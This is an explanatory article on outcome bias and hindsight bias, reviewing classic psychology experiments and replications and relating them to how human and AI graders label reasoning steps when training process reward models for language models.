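# Outcome bias and hindsight bias in judging the quality of reasoning steps

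## What are outcome bias and hindsight bias, and how are reasoning steps graded?

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the quality of a decision by how it turned out, even when the result adds nothing relevant to what the judge already knows. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know a result, to overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand. Both can affect anyone who reviews a choice after the fact, such as a court in a malpractice suit or a voter in an election. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes a 1662 logic textbook in which Antoine Arnauld criticizes people for blaming someone who acted wisely and was merely unlucky.

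The same situation now arises in the training of AI systems. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, solve hard problems by writing out intermediate reasoning before they give an answer. Developers grade the individual steps of that reasoning and use the grades to train or test other models. Many of the people and programs that grade the steps have access to the correct final answer while grading, so they may give a step a better grade than it deserves because the model's final answer was right.

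### Two routes from a result to a rating

Baron and Hershey gave their subjects cases like this one. A 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, in the other the man dies, and everything else stays the same. The result can change a reader's rating of the physician's decision by two routes, which Baron and Hershey drew as a diagram, roughly like this:

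```
result ------------------------------------> rating of the decision
   |                                               ^
   +----> judged probability of the result --------+
```

Along the lower route, the reader learns that the man died, comes to think that death was much more likely than 8%, and rates the decision lower because a riskier operation is a worse choice. The inflated probability is hindsight bias. Along the upper route, the reader still believes the risk was 8% but rates the decision lower anyway. This direct effect is outcome bias. Let the rating be $R = f(p(o), o)$, where $o$ is the result and $p$ is the judged probability. Hindsight bias is the dependence of $p$ on $o$, and outcome bias is the dependence of $f$ on $o$ when $p$ stays fixed. To isolate the direct effect, Baron and Hershey told subjects the probabilities or otherwise limited what they could infer about them,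 and found outcome bias in all five experiments. They expected the two biases to often push ratings in the same direction outside the laboratory.

Baron and Hershey's definition of outcome bias covers ratings of quality, not blame. It can make sense to punish people more when the damage is worse, because a judge seldom knows exactly what the culprit knew, and the severity of the harm is a clue to how careless he was. An earlier finding that people hold a driver more "responsible" for a worse accident therefore did not settle whether people show outcome bias, so Baron and Hershey asked about the quality of the thinking instead.

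Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the classic demonstration of hindsight bias, reported that people who had learned how an event ended judged that ending more likely and were largely unaware that the knowledge had affected them. His retrospective essay *Hindsight bias* credits Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, which traced how critics came to blame the navy commander, Kimmel, for missing signals that had been buried in noise before the attack. The essay also distinguishes the bias from the genuine learning that can come from knowing what happened. The 1975 result needs some caution, because FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the study, of which one succeeded and two failed.

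A judge who takes notice of a result is not thereby biased. Baron and Hershey sort what there is to know about the possible outcomes of a decision into three classes:

- Actor Information is what only the decision maker knew when deciding.
- Judge Information is what only the judge knows when evaluating. In their cases it consists of the result.
- Joint Information is what both of them know.

The result has no direct bearing on quality, because it came too late to guide the choice or any advice about it. It can still be evidence about Actor Information. Suppose a nurse leaves a bed railing down and the patient falls out. The fall is some evidence that the patient was sleeping badly that night, which the nurse could see and the judge could not, so a judge who thinks worse of the nurse because of it may be reasoning well. But the result is useful in this way only when the judge lacks some of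 the Actor Information. Baron and Hershey gave their subjects every relevant fact that the decision maker had, so that any remaining effect of the result on the rating would be bias.

### What graders mark

Chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out on the way to an answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) treat a solution as a sequence of steps, one per line, with the final answer on the last line. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write in a similar format so that they could separate the steps easily. What counts as a step therefore depends partly on layout, and one line may contain a single multiplication while the next contains three inferences.

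A solution to 16/64 + 1/2 might first "cancel the sixes" in 16/64 to get 1/4, then add 1/2 to get 3/4. The final answer is right, but the first step is invalid because no rule of arithmetic allows striking out a shared digit. A step is valid if it follows from what precedes it, whatever the final answer turns out to be. The same method turns 26/64 into 2/4, when 26/64 is really 13/32. Trivial cases aside, the only two-digit fractions below one for which it gives the right result are 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Because 16/64 does equal 1/4, a grader who checked only the numbers would miss the error in the method.

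*Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (Ekhad, 2017) describes an algorithm for finding such fractions. In the foreword, Doron Zeilberger retells a story from the writer Haim Shapira, who reduced 16/64 this way in front of a class of engineering students and heard no comment for more than a minute and a half. The students may have let it pass because the answer was right or because they weren't paying attention.

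Baron and Hershey's terms are unusually easy to apply to a written solution. The problem and the steps are Joint Information. Whether the cancellation is legitimate depends only on what is written, so the model's private workings are irrelevant and there is no Actor Information to infer. The reference answer, 3/4, is Judge Information. A grader who could check the cancellation but passes it because the final answer is right shows outcome bias. A grader who, after seeing the 3/4, overestimates how likely this opening was to lead to a right answer shows hindsight bias. For a grader who lacks the skill to check the step, however, a right answer is some evidence that the working was sound.

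Ordinary word problems also produce right answers with wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues had people check the reasoning in solutions that models wrote to grade-school problems, looking only at those with correct final answers. In the best earlier work they knew of, 14.0% of such solutions contained at least one wrong step, and their own training reduced this to 3.4%. The 3.4% is a rough estimate that could range from 0 to 6.8%, depending on whether both raters had to agree on an error or one was enough. The models date from 2022.

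A step label marks a single step as right or wrong, or gives it a score. A false positive is an invalid step labeled "right", and a false negative is a valid step labeled "wrong", so a grader who passes the cancellation produces a false positive. Labels come from people, AI graders or automatic procedures. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels from human graders, who could see the correct final answers. An AI grader is either a general language model prompted to give a verdict on each step or a specially trained scorer whose marks are then used to train a smaller model. Automatic procedures compute rollout labels. A model called the completer continues the solution several times from a given step, and the label depends on how many of these continuations, or rollouts, reach the correct final answer.

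Most such labels are used to train a process reward model, which scores each step of new solutions, whereas an outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution. Step labels let developers locate an error, which a wrong final answer alone does not. Developers use the step scores to pick the best of many attempts at a problem, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it produces. To rank whole solutions, they have to combine the step scores. Lightman and colleagues get their best results by multiplying them, while Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, take the lowest. Under either rule, one very low step score gives the whole solution a low score, so the ranking of the solution that cancels the sixes depends heavily on the score of its opening line.

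### Three meanings of a good step

That score depends on how the model's makers defined a good step, and they have used at least three definitions. A good step may be one that is valid, one that makes progress by bringing the solution closer to its end, or one that is likely to lead to the right answer. Four ways of starting the sum 16/64 + 1/2 show how a step can meet one definition but not another.

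| Opening step | Valid? | Makes progress? | Likely to lead to 3/4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide top and bottom of 16/64 by 16, giving 1/4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rewrite 16/64 as 32/128 | yes | no | yes |
| Cancel the sixes, giving 1/4 | no | by luck | yes |
| Add the tops and add the bottoms, giving 17/66 | no | no | no |

On a hard problem, such as one from an olympiad, the opening of a solution can be valid and make progress but still be unlikely to lead to the right answer if the solver is too weak to finish. Unlike validity, this likelihood always depends on who finishes the solution.

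Lightman and colleagues built progress into their labels. Their instructions count a step as neutral if it is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and as positive if it also moves towards the solution. All other steps are negative. By that scheme 32/128 earns a neutral label and division by 16 a positive one. (The body of the same paper describes neutral a little differently, as the label for ambiguous steps, including poor suggestions that are technically valid.)

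Most definitions of a process reward model leave progress aside and choose between validity and likely success. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, train theirs to predict whether each step is correct, and note that other authors define such models by the chance that a partial solution will end in a right answer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) is also on the side of validity, since it treats a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. For Shao and colleagues, by contrast, the quality of a step is "its potential to deduce the correct answer". Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, put the same idea as a probability,

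$$q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_t),$$

where $x$ is the problem and $s_1, \ldots, s_t$ are the steps so far.

The same score can mean different things depending on whether a model predicts validity or success. A step is either valid or not, so a validity score of 0.5 expresses doubt. A success score of 0.5 may instead be a confident estimate that half of all continuations would reach the right answer. Li and colleagues separate doubt from the estimate itself by having their model predict both a success probability and how far to trust it. On the step that cancels the sixes, an ideal validity model would give a score near 0 and an ideal success model a score near 1. Both would be correct by their own definitions, but it would be a mistake to read the score near 1 as a judgment of the arithmetic.

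That reading is easy to take from the literature. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a process reward model as estimating whether a step is "useful or correct", without distinguishing the two. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), reasoning goes wrong when it enters a state from which it cannot reach the right answer, and a solution that never enters such a state counts as correct reasoning. The cancelling solution reaches 3/4, so by this definition it never goes wrong. Li and colleagues train a model on how many of 16 continuations of each partial solution succeed, and one of their tests is how well the model detects erroneous steps.

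Instructions to human graders can also blur the distinction. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution, defined as a step that expresses incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The solver doesn't have to undo the cancellation to reach 3/4. Whether the step expresses incorrect information depends on whether the annotator judges the equation, which is true, or the method, which is invalid.

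If the annotator does catch the error, Uesato and colleagues label every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, because their labels record whether the steps so far are correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* also labels partial solutions, because later steps inherit the error. Lightman and colleagues, in the main phase of their data collection, stopped at the first negative step. As a result, the line 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 is labelled wrong or not labelled at all, even though its arithmetic is correct.

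## Do people rate the same decision higher when it turns out well?

The best-controlled evidence that a result can distort a rating comes from Baron and Hershey's five experiments on undergraduates. But in the medical experiments, a third or more of the paired ratings did not differ.

### Students rating doctors and gamblers

In Experiment 1, 20 students each rated 15 medical decisions, including the bypass operation, on a scale from −3 to 3. A rating of 3 meant the decision was clearly correct and the opposite inexcusable, 0 meant the decision and its opposite were equally good, and −3 meant the decision was incorrect and inexcusable. Fourteen of the cases formed seven pairs, and the two cases in a pair differed only in their outcome. The cases in each pair were presented as far apart in the sequence as possible.

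| Decision | Mean after success | Mean after failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Heart surgery, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Liver surgery, physician decides | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.75 |
| Liver surgery, patient decides | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Ordering a worthless test | 1.15 | 1.20 | −0.05 |
| Choosing one of two equally good tests, which then indicates disease A | −0.07 | −1.30 | 1.23 |
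| The same choice, but the test indicates disease B | −0.22 | −1.35 | 1.13 |

On average, success raised the rating by 0.70. Students rated the successful case higher in 44.3% of the 140 pairs, the failed case higher in 9.3%, and both the same in 46.4%. Many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the design probably understates the effect.

In the last two rows, the correct rating can be calculated. A physician has to find out which of two equally likely diseases a patient has. Surgery always cures disease A and cures disease B a third of the time. Test 1 correctly identifies 92% of patients with A and 80% of patients with B, while Test 2 identifies 86% and 98%. The chance of a cure is the same with either test:

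$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.92) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.80)\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}(0.86) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.98)\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} \;\approx\; 0.593$$

The physician picks Test 1, and the correct rating is 0. The students' average rating was close to 0 after a success and more than a point below it after a failure. The failure may have caused all of the error, or the students may have preferred Test 2 from the start because its two percentages add up to more. In that case, they would have rated the choice of Test 1 below 0 without knowing the result, and the success would have raised their rating to about the correct value by coincidence. We can't tell which happened without a group of students who learned no result.

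A student might also have suspected that the physician knew something the case description left out, and it would then be reasonable to think worse of him after a death. Patients are less likely to have had such knowledge, but the outcome still shifted ratings of their decisions by 0.48, compared with 0.80 for physicians' decisions. The suspicion may therefore explain part of the effect.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have considered the result. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet those seven had rated successes higher than failures. Four of the eight believed the result had not influenced them, but their ratings of successes and failures differed by averages of 0.43, 0.29, 1.43 and 0.71.

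In Experiment 2, 41 new students rated decisions on a wider scale, from −30 to 30. Success raised their ratings of physicians' decisions to operate by 4.97 points and of patients' decisions by 4.15. In a new case, a woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician agree to treat it at once only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy women. Even a positive X-ray would raise the probability only to 0.04/0.23, or about 17%, which is below the 20% threshold. The X-ray therefore could not change the treatment, and the physician should skip it.

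The students got this the wrong way round. They gave the physician who ordered the X-ray 16.8 points if the woman turned out to be healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer, while the physician who skipped it got −1.0 and −9.3. So the physician who made the right choice received negative ratings, and a bad result lowered them further. (These means imply an average effect of about 7 points, twice the 3.50 that Baron and Hershey report for the testing cases.)

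Real medical decisions are rarely as clear-cut as these descriptions, and the students may not have believed they had all the facts. In Experiment 3, 40 students therefore rated people who chose between sums of money and gambles, on the understanding that a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble. In one case, a man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. His decision to gamble scored 7.5 points when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Across four such pairs, the winning gamble scored an average of 9.91 points higher than the losing one.

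The students also learned what the man would have won if he had chosen differently. When he took the $200, they gave his decision 15.1 points if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. On average, the result of the option not chosen changed ratings by 5.03 points, about half as much as the actual result did.

People often call a decision bad when they only mean that it ended badly, so in Experiment 4 Baron and Hershey asked 29 students to also rate how competent the physician would be in future, on a scale from 0 to 100. Students in a pilot study had pointed out that a death may reflect poor surgical skill, so the instructions said that other hospital staff performed the operation and that the physician had no say in choosing them. For each rating, Baron and Hershey excluded students who thought that results should count towards it.

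The effect remained but was small, at 2.90 points on the 61-point decision scale and 3.41 on the competence scale. The students gave the lucky and the unlucky physician the same competence rating in 62.0% of pairs. Some of the students who thought outcomes should count believed luck was a lasting trait, and one wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions."

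In these four experiments, each student saw both results for the same decision, which may have led them to think the result mattered. In Experiment 5, each person saw only one. The 111 subjects were students in Baron's course on thinking and decision making. They imagined a classmate choosing a deck of cards for both of them, with each winning $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was ordinary, with 26 red cards and 26 black, and the other was a "mystery deck" with unknown proportions. The classmate chose one deck for the first draw and switched to the other for the second, and the pair either won both times or lost both times. Before and after reading this, the students said how much they would pay, or would have to be paid, to let the classmate choose for them.

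A red card from the mystery deck is a sign that the deck contains many red cards, so a classmate who wins with it should stay with it, and one who loses should switch. The classmate who started with the mystery deck and switched therefore decided better in the losing version than in the winning one. But students tended to trust this classmate more after wins and less after losses. After two wins, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. When the classmate started with the ordinary deck, 5 became more willing and none less after wins, while 2 became more willing and 8 less after losses. The remaining 67 students did not change their minds. Of the students whose trust rose after wins or fell after losses, only one mentioned the result when explaining a rating of the classmate.

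### Does a result make some arguments stand out?

Baron and Hershey suggested three reasons for the effect. People may apply the rule that bad results come from bad decisions, which usually works, even in cases where it doesn't. They may think of luck as a property of the person. Or the result may make some arguments more salient. When a patient dies on the operating table, for example, the risk of death may seem a stronger reason not to operate, even to a reader who tries to ignore the death.

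They tested only the third explanation directly. After each rating in Experiments 2 and 3, the students scored the importance of several arguments, such as that the operation might cause death and that this would be worse than living ten more years without the operation. The researchers added up the scores of the arguments for the decision and subtracted the scores of the arguments against it. If results affect ratings by making some arguments more salient, this balance should be more favorable to the decision after a success than after a failure.

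| Cases | Effect of a better result on the rating | Did it also shift the balance of arguments? |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery, physician decides | 4.97 | yes |
| Surgery, patient decides | 4.15 | no |
| Cancer X-ray | 3.50 (as reported) | no |
| Gambles, the result obtained | 9.91 | yes |
| Gambles, the result missed | 5.03 | no |

The balance shifted in two of the five sets of cases, while the ratings shifted in all five. Baron and Hershey also tested whether the result changed how desirable the students found each possible outcome, and found a clear effect only for physicians' decisions to operate. They could not explain why physicians' and patients' decisions differed, and they concluded that salience explains at most part of the result's effect on ratings. It may explain even less, because the students scored the arguments after rating the decision and may have picked scores that justified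 their ratings.

### A replication with 692 people

Twenty students are too few to measure the size of an effect precisely. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery cases from Experiment 1 online with 692 participants, and registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Each participant read one version, in which either the physician or the patient decided and the operation either succeeded or failed. Before giving a rating, participants had to show that they had read the case by correctly answering four questions, including whether the operation had succeeded.

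The mean rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Physicians' decisions averaged 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, and patients' decisions averaged 1.76 and 0.90. The effect size d, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, was 1.10 for physicians and 0.77 for patients. Both are large or nearly so by the usual conventions in psychology. Participants who read about a failure still leaned slightly towards the operation on average, but they disagreed more, with a standard deviation of 1.47 compared with 0.81 after success.

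The corresponding effects in 1988 were smaller, at 0.53 for physicians and 0.21 for patients. Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing the two studies directly, because the older figures come from people who rated both versions. Nobody in the new study could repeat a remembered rating, which may have made the effect larger. The researchers point out that asking whether the operation had succeeded may also have enlarged it by drawing attention to the result.

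The participants also disagreed with the 1988 students about what a rating should reflect. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that they should definitely take the outcome into account, their average answer was 4.44 after success and 4.20 after failure. Most of them were therefore following a rule that they endorsed. The effect is still outcome bias by the definition used here, because the case gives the risk of death and the result adds no information about it. But it is harder to call the effect a lapse from the participants' own standards, as Baron and Hershey could with their students. The wording of the question may partly explain the difference in views. Baron and Hershey asked about the quality of the thinking, whereas Aiyer and colleagues report asking participants only to evaluate the decision.

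Evidence of such a lapse comes from the 44 people who answered 1 or 2, meaning that the outcome should not count. (The discussion section once mistakenly describes them as the people who thought outcomes important.) They rated the decision at 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure, a difference of d = 0.64. With so few people, the estimate is rough. They also gave their opinion about outcomes after reading the result and rating the decision, and the result had some influence on that opinion (the averages were 4.44 and 4.20). The people who said the outcome should not count after reading about a success may therefore have differed from those who said so after reading about a failure. Experiment 4 of 1988 has the same weakness, since the students answered the equivalent question at the end.

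Neither the replication nor the original experiment included a group that wasn't told the outcome, so they can't show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

The replication gives some hints about the causes. Participants held the decision maker more responsible after a success than after a failure (6.01 against 5.51 on a seven-point scale), the opposite of what one would expect if the low ratings came from a wish to blame someone. When the operation succeeded, they were also more inclined to think that most people would have chosen it, and in an exploratory analysis this belief accounted for about 15% of the effect. In their explanations, 48 participants raised ethical concerns, often that the patient should have decided, and 45 of these had read a version in which the physician decided. The operation failed in the version read by 29 of those 45 and succeeded in the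 version read by the other 16. The physician had taken the choice away from the patient in both versions, but more people objected when the patient died. This fits the idea that a bad result makes the arguments against a decision stand out more, and it may help explain why the effect was larger for physicians.

These results all come from a single scenario that was meant to be a close call. Baron and Hershey chose the 8% risk because pilot data suggested that it would make the decision look difficult. A grader who checks a multiplication in a written solution answers a much clearer question, and these studies do not show how much knowing the result would affect that judgment.

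### Experts, and judges with money at stake

Experts might do better than undergraduates and online participants, who have little experience of judging surgery. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. The cases came from a study of closed claims against anesthesiologists, according to *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a meeting report from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation. For each case the researchers wrote a second version, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care in each case as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

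The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. Severity had a significant effect in 15 of the 21 pairs.

These reviewers resemble graders of reasoning steps more closely than the students do, because they were experts sorting other people's work into a few categories. The shift of about 30 points is large enough to matter in practice, because findings of substandard care in such claims depend on reviewers like them. The study is weaker than the student experiments in that Baron and Hershey spelled out the risks, whereas the anesthesiologists worked from a case summary and their own sense of prudent practice. A permanent injury might reasonably lead a reviewer to suspect a slow reaction that the summary failed to mention, so some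 of the 30 points may be sound inference. Every patient in the study also came to some harm, so it compares bad outcomes only with worse ones.

*Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) reports a laboratory game played for real money. One player, the principal, wins $6 if a six-sided die lands on one of her winning numbers. She starts with one such number, and a second player, the agent, can buy her up to four more at 50 cents each from his own $13. The number he buys is his effort, and she sees it exactly, so she doesn't have to infer it from the outcome. She can then punish him by taking up to $4 from his earnings, at a cost to herself of 25 cents per dollar. The researchers ran the game with 266 people at two American universities, in sessions of 13 rounds with a new partner each time.

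When principals saw both the effort and the roll of the die, they took about $1.50 from the agent after bad luck and about 50 cents after good luck. Bad luck increased the punishment as much as a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. In another version of the game, a comparison the surgery studies lacked, the principal learned the roll only after choosing the punishment. Punishments in that version followed the agent's effort twice as closely, so knowing the roll had made principals less sensitive to effort. Agents who had bought fewer than four numbers bought 0.12 more in the next round for each dollar they lost to punishment, while agents who had bought all four and were still punished bought 0.19 fewer.

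A principal who loses ends up poorer than the agent, so she might punish out of envy or disappointment. To check this, Brownback and Kuhn recruited outsiders online to set the punishments. The outsiders had only $3.50, and the die did not affect their earnings. They responded to bad luck just as strongly as the principals had, with an effect equivalent to 1.4 standard deviations of effort.

The researchers think that luck changes people's beliefs about the agent. They showed other outsiders one round of an agent's play and paid them for guessing his average effort over all 13 rounds. Bad luck lowered the guesses by as much as a 0.25 standard deviation drop in effort would have. That supports the explanation but leaves much of the punishment unaccounted for. If people punished an agent purely for the kind of person they took him to be, luck should have the same weight relative to effort in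 the guesses as in the punishments, but its relative weight in the guesses was less than a fifth as large (0.25 versus 1.4).

Few principals tried to avoid the effect. When they could choose whether to see the die before deciding on a punishment, nearly 90% looked if it was free, and 30% were willing to pay to look. The agents seem to have understood the effect better than the principals did. When they controlled the information, they were nearly twice as likely to reveal good luck as bad, and they received smaller punishments as a result.

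Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot ensure that a judge knows everything the decision maker knew, so they look for results that depend heavily on luck. A basketball team that loses by one point has usually played about as well as one that wins by one point, so the result is weak evidence about the coach's strategy. Yet professional coaches are more likely to change their strategy after a narrow loss than after a narrow win, according to a 2015 study by Lefgren, Platt and Price that Aiyer and colleagues cite. Brownback and Kuhn point to similar findings in business and politics. Competent chief executives who face a market downturn are more likely to be penalized than incompetent ones who get lucky, and economic events beyond politicians' control affect their chances of reelection.

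The field findings are harder to interpret than the experiments. Voters and company boards often don't know how well someone has performed, and may reasonably treat a result as evidence of it. Coaches know far more, but they are judging their own decisions, which Baron and Hershey did not study. A coach may also change his strategy after a narrow loss because fans and owners expect him to, even if he thinks no worse of the old one.

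## How does knowing the result change what people think could have been foreseen?

Baron and Hershey told their readers the risk of death so that the result could not change what they thought the risk had been. Most people who review a decision have no such figure and must estimate how likely the result was, usually after learning what happened. Fischhoff's 1975 experiments measured how much knowing the result changes that estimate, and whether people can undo the change when asked.

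### A war with four endings

Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage contained reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains and had trouble even finding the enemy in the mountains. The four possible endings Fischhoff offered were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. He wanted an event that students could reason about without knowing the real ending, which was a British victory.

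One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence that stated one of the endings as fact, so three of these groups read a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, based on the passage. The table gives the average estimates, in percent, from groups of 20 English-speaking students in Jerusalem.

| Ending the group had read | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate, no peace | Stalemate, peace |
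|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 21.3 | 32.3 | 12.3 |
| British victory | 57.2 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 30.3 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Stalemate, no peace | 25.7 | 17.0 | 48.0 | 9.9 |
| Stalemate, peace | 33.0 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 27.0 |

Each informed group gave its own ending a higher probability than the uninformed group did, whether or not the ending was true. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, with different students and with three other events (a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases). Informed students gave higher estimates for all 24 endings he tested, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and 10.8 on average. The estimated odds of an ending roughly doubled when students believed it had happened, and they rose most for endings that uninformed students thought unlikely. But only 2.1% of the informed students gave their ending a probability of 100%.

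The students also rated how relevant each statement in the passage was to the ending, on a seven-point scale. One statement said that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. In a Hebrew-speaking group, students who read that the British had won gave it an average rating of 5.78, compared with 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who were not told the ending. So the ending affected which facts seemed relevant to the students, as well as how likely they judged it to be.

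It can be reasonable to think an outcome was more likely after learning that it happened. Fischhoff imagined a judge who has seen four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas also win a fifth, the judge can properly raise their chances from two in four to three in five. Someone who reads that the Gurkhas won has likewise learned something about Gurkhas. To show a bias, Fischhoff had to find out whether people could distinguish between what they had learned from the result and what they would have thought without it.

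In Fischhoff's second experiment, 80 new students read the same passages and endings, and he asked them to answer as if they had not known what happened. Their estimates for the reported ending still exceeded those of uninformed students by 9.2 points on average, close to the 10.8 in the first experiment. In one therapy case, they gave the reported ending a 19.6% chance, against 6.3% from uninformed students. Informed students gave the higher estimate in 13 of 16 comparisons, and two of the three exceptions came from the Gurkha war. There, students who read of a British victory gave it 29.8%, against 29.4% from uninformed students. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except sampling error. Another weakness is that the uninformed students had taken part in the first experiment, so students were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

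In Fischhoff's third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. The guesses of those who did not know the ending themselves were within about 3.5 points of the real answers. Those who knew it credited the others with too much foresight, overestimating the probability they had given the reported ending in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average. For example, the uninformed guessers thought others would give a Gurkha victory 24.5%, but the guessers who had read of a Gurkha victory thought others would give it 42.6%.

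### Two ways to measure the bias

Researchers have mostly used one of two designs, which Roese and Vohs call the hypothetical design and the memory design (*Hindsight bias*, 2012). In the hypothetical design, one group knows the result but answers as if it did not, and another group answers without knowing the result. In the memory design, each person makes an estimate, learns the result, and then tries to recall the estimate.

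Suppose graders read the opening lines of a solution and estimate how likely it is to reach the right answer.

| Design | Estimate without the result | Estimate with the result | Hindsight bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 40% (group A) | 55% (group B, answering as if uninformed) | 15 points |
| Memory | 40% (a grader, beforehand) | 48% (the same grader, recalling the 40%) | 8 points |

Forgetting alone can produce errors in the second row, so researchers also test people who never learn the result. If these people misremember their estimates as higher about as often as lower, while people who know the result misremember theirs as closer to it, that shift towards the result is hindsight bias. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth used the memory design when President Nixon was about to visit China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Their subjects estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with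 Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not.

A grader who sees the reference answer before reading the first step is like group B. This grader never formed an opinion without knowing the answer, so they have none to remember and can only try to imagine one. The memory design better matches a grader who marks the steps first, then sees the answer and revises the marks.

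### How large is it?

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of r = 0.17 between knowing the result and the size of the estimate, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies, 12 of them unpublished, and found an average effect of d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). The two results are close, since r = 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35 when the groups are of equal size. If estimates follow a bell curve, d = 0.39 means that a typical person who knows the result gives a higher estimate than about 65% of people who don't.

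An effect of this size matters only when a judgment is close. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the bias might change the decisions of at most 7–27% of people, and possibly none, depending on how familiar the task was and what sort of result people learned.

Both analyses found a larger effect for "almanac" questions, which ask for a fact such as the height of a tower, than for other material. Guilbault and colleagues also found a larger effect for neutral results than for good or bad ones, and that attempts to reduce the bias had failed. A mathematics problem with a known answer is more like an almanac question than like a war, and the answer is neutral for the grader. If the comparison holds, one would not expect the bias to be unusually weak in grading.

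The analyses differ on expertise, which matters more for grading. In the 1991 analysis, the bias was smaller when people were familiar with the task. According to Roese and Vohs, the 2004 analysis defined expertise more tightly and found no relation between expertise and the bias.

Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment also disagree. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) reports a very close replication with 890 people. FORRT gives its average effect as d = 0.60, larger than in either meta-analysis. In a second study with 608 people, the same team repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff on judgments about the future and found d = 0.40 (FORRT, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*). But *Hindsight bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered replication of Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in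 Brazil, found no significant difference between informed and uninformed judgments. The pooled effect across all its comparisons was only d = 0.12. The other failed replication that FORRT lists, by Pinto in 2024, also looked at depressive symptoms, as Seda and colleagues did, so the two may not be independent. The meta-analyses include far more studies, and the bias is probably real on average. Its strength in one scenario with one group of people is much less predictable, as results for the Gurkha war scenario suggested in 1975.

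### "I said so", "it had to happen", "I knew it"

People can be wise after the event in more than one way. Roese and Vohs distinguish three:

- Distorted memory is misremembering an earlier judgment as closer to the result ("I said it would happen").
- Felt inevitability is the belief that, given the circumstances, things could hardly have gone otherwise.
- Felt foreseeability is the belief that one could personally have predicted the result.

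Their example of the harm this can do is a malpractice trial. A physician fails to see a tumor on an early X-ray, which looks fine to the unaided eye. A later X-ray shows the tumor clearly, and a second physician testifies that the first should have seen it on the early X-ray.

Blank, Nestler and colleagues (2008), in *How many hindsight biases are there?*, used political elections to test whether distorted memory, felt foreseeability and felt inevitability occur together. In three studies, they found essentially no correlation between distorted memory and felt foreseeability. The two usually differed in size and sometimes went in opposite directions. A fourth study similarly separated distorted memory from felt inevitability.

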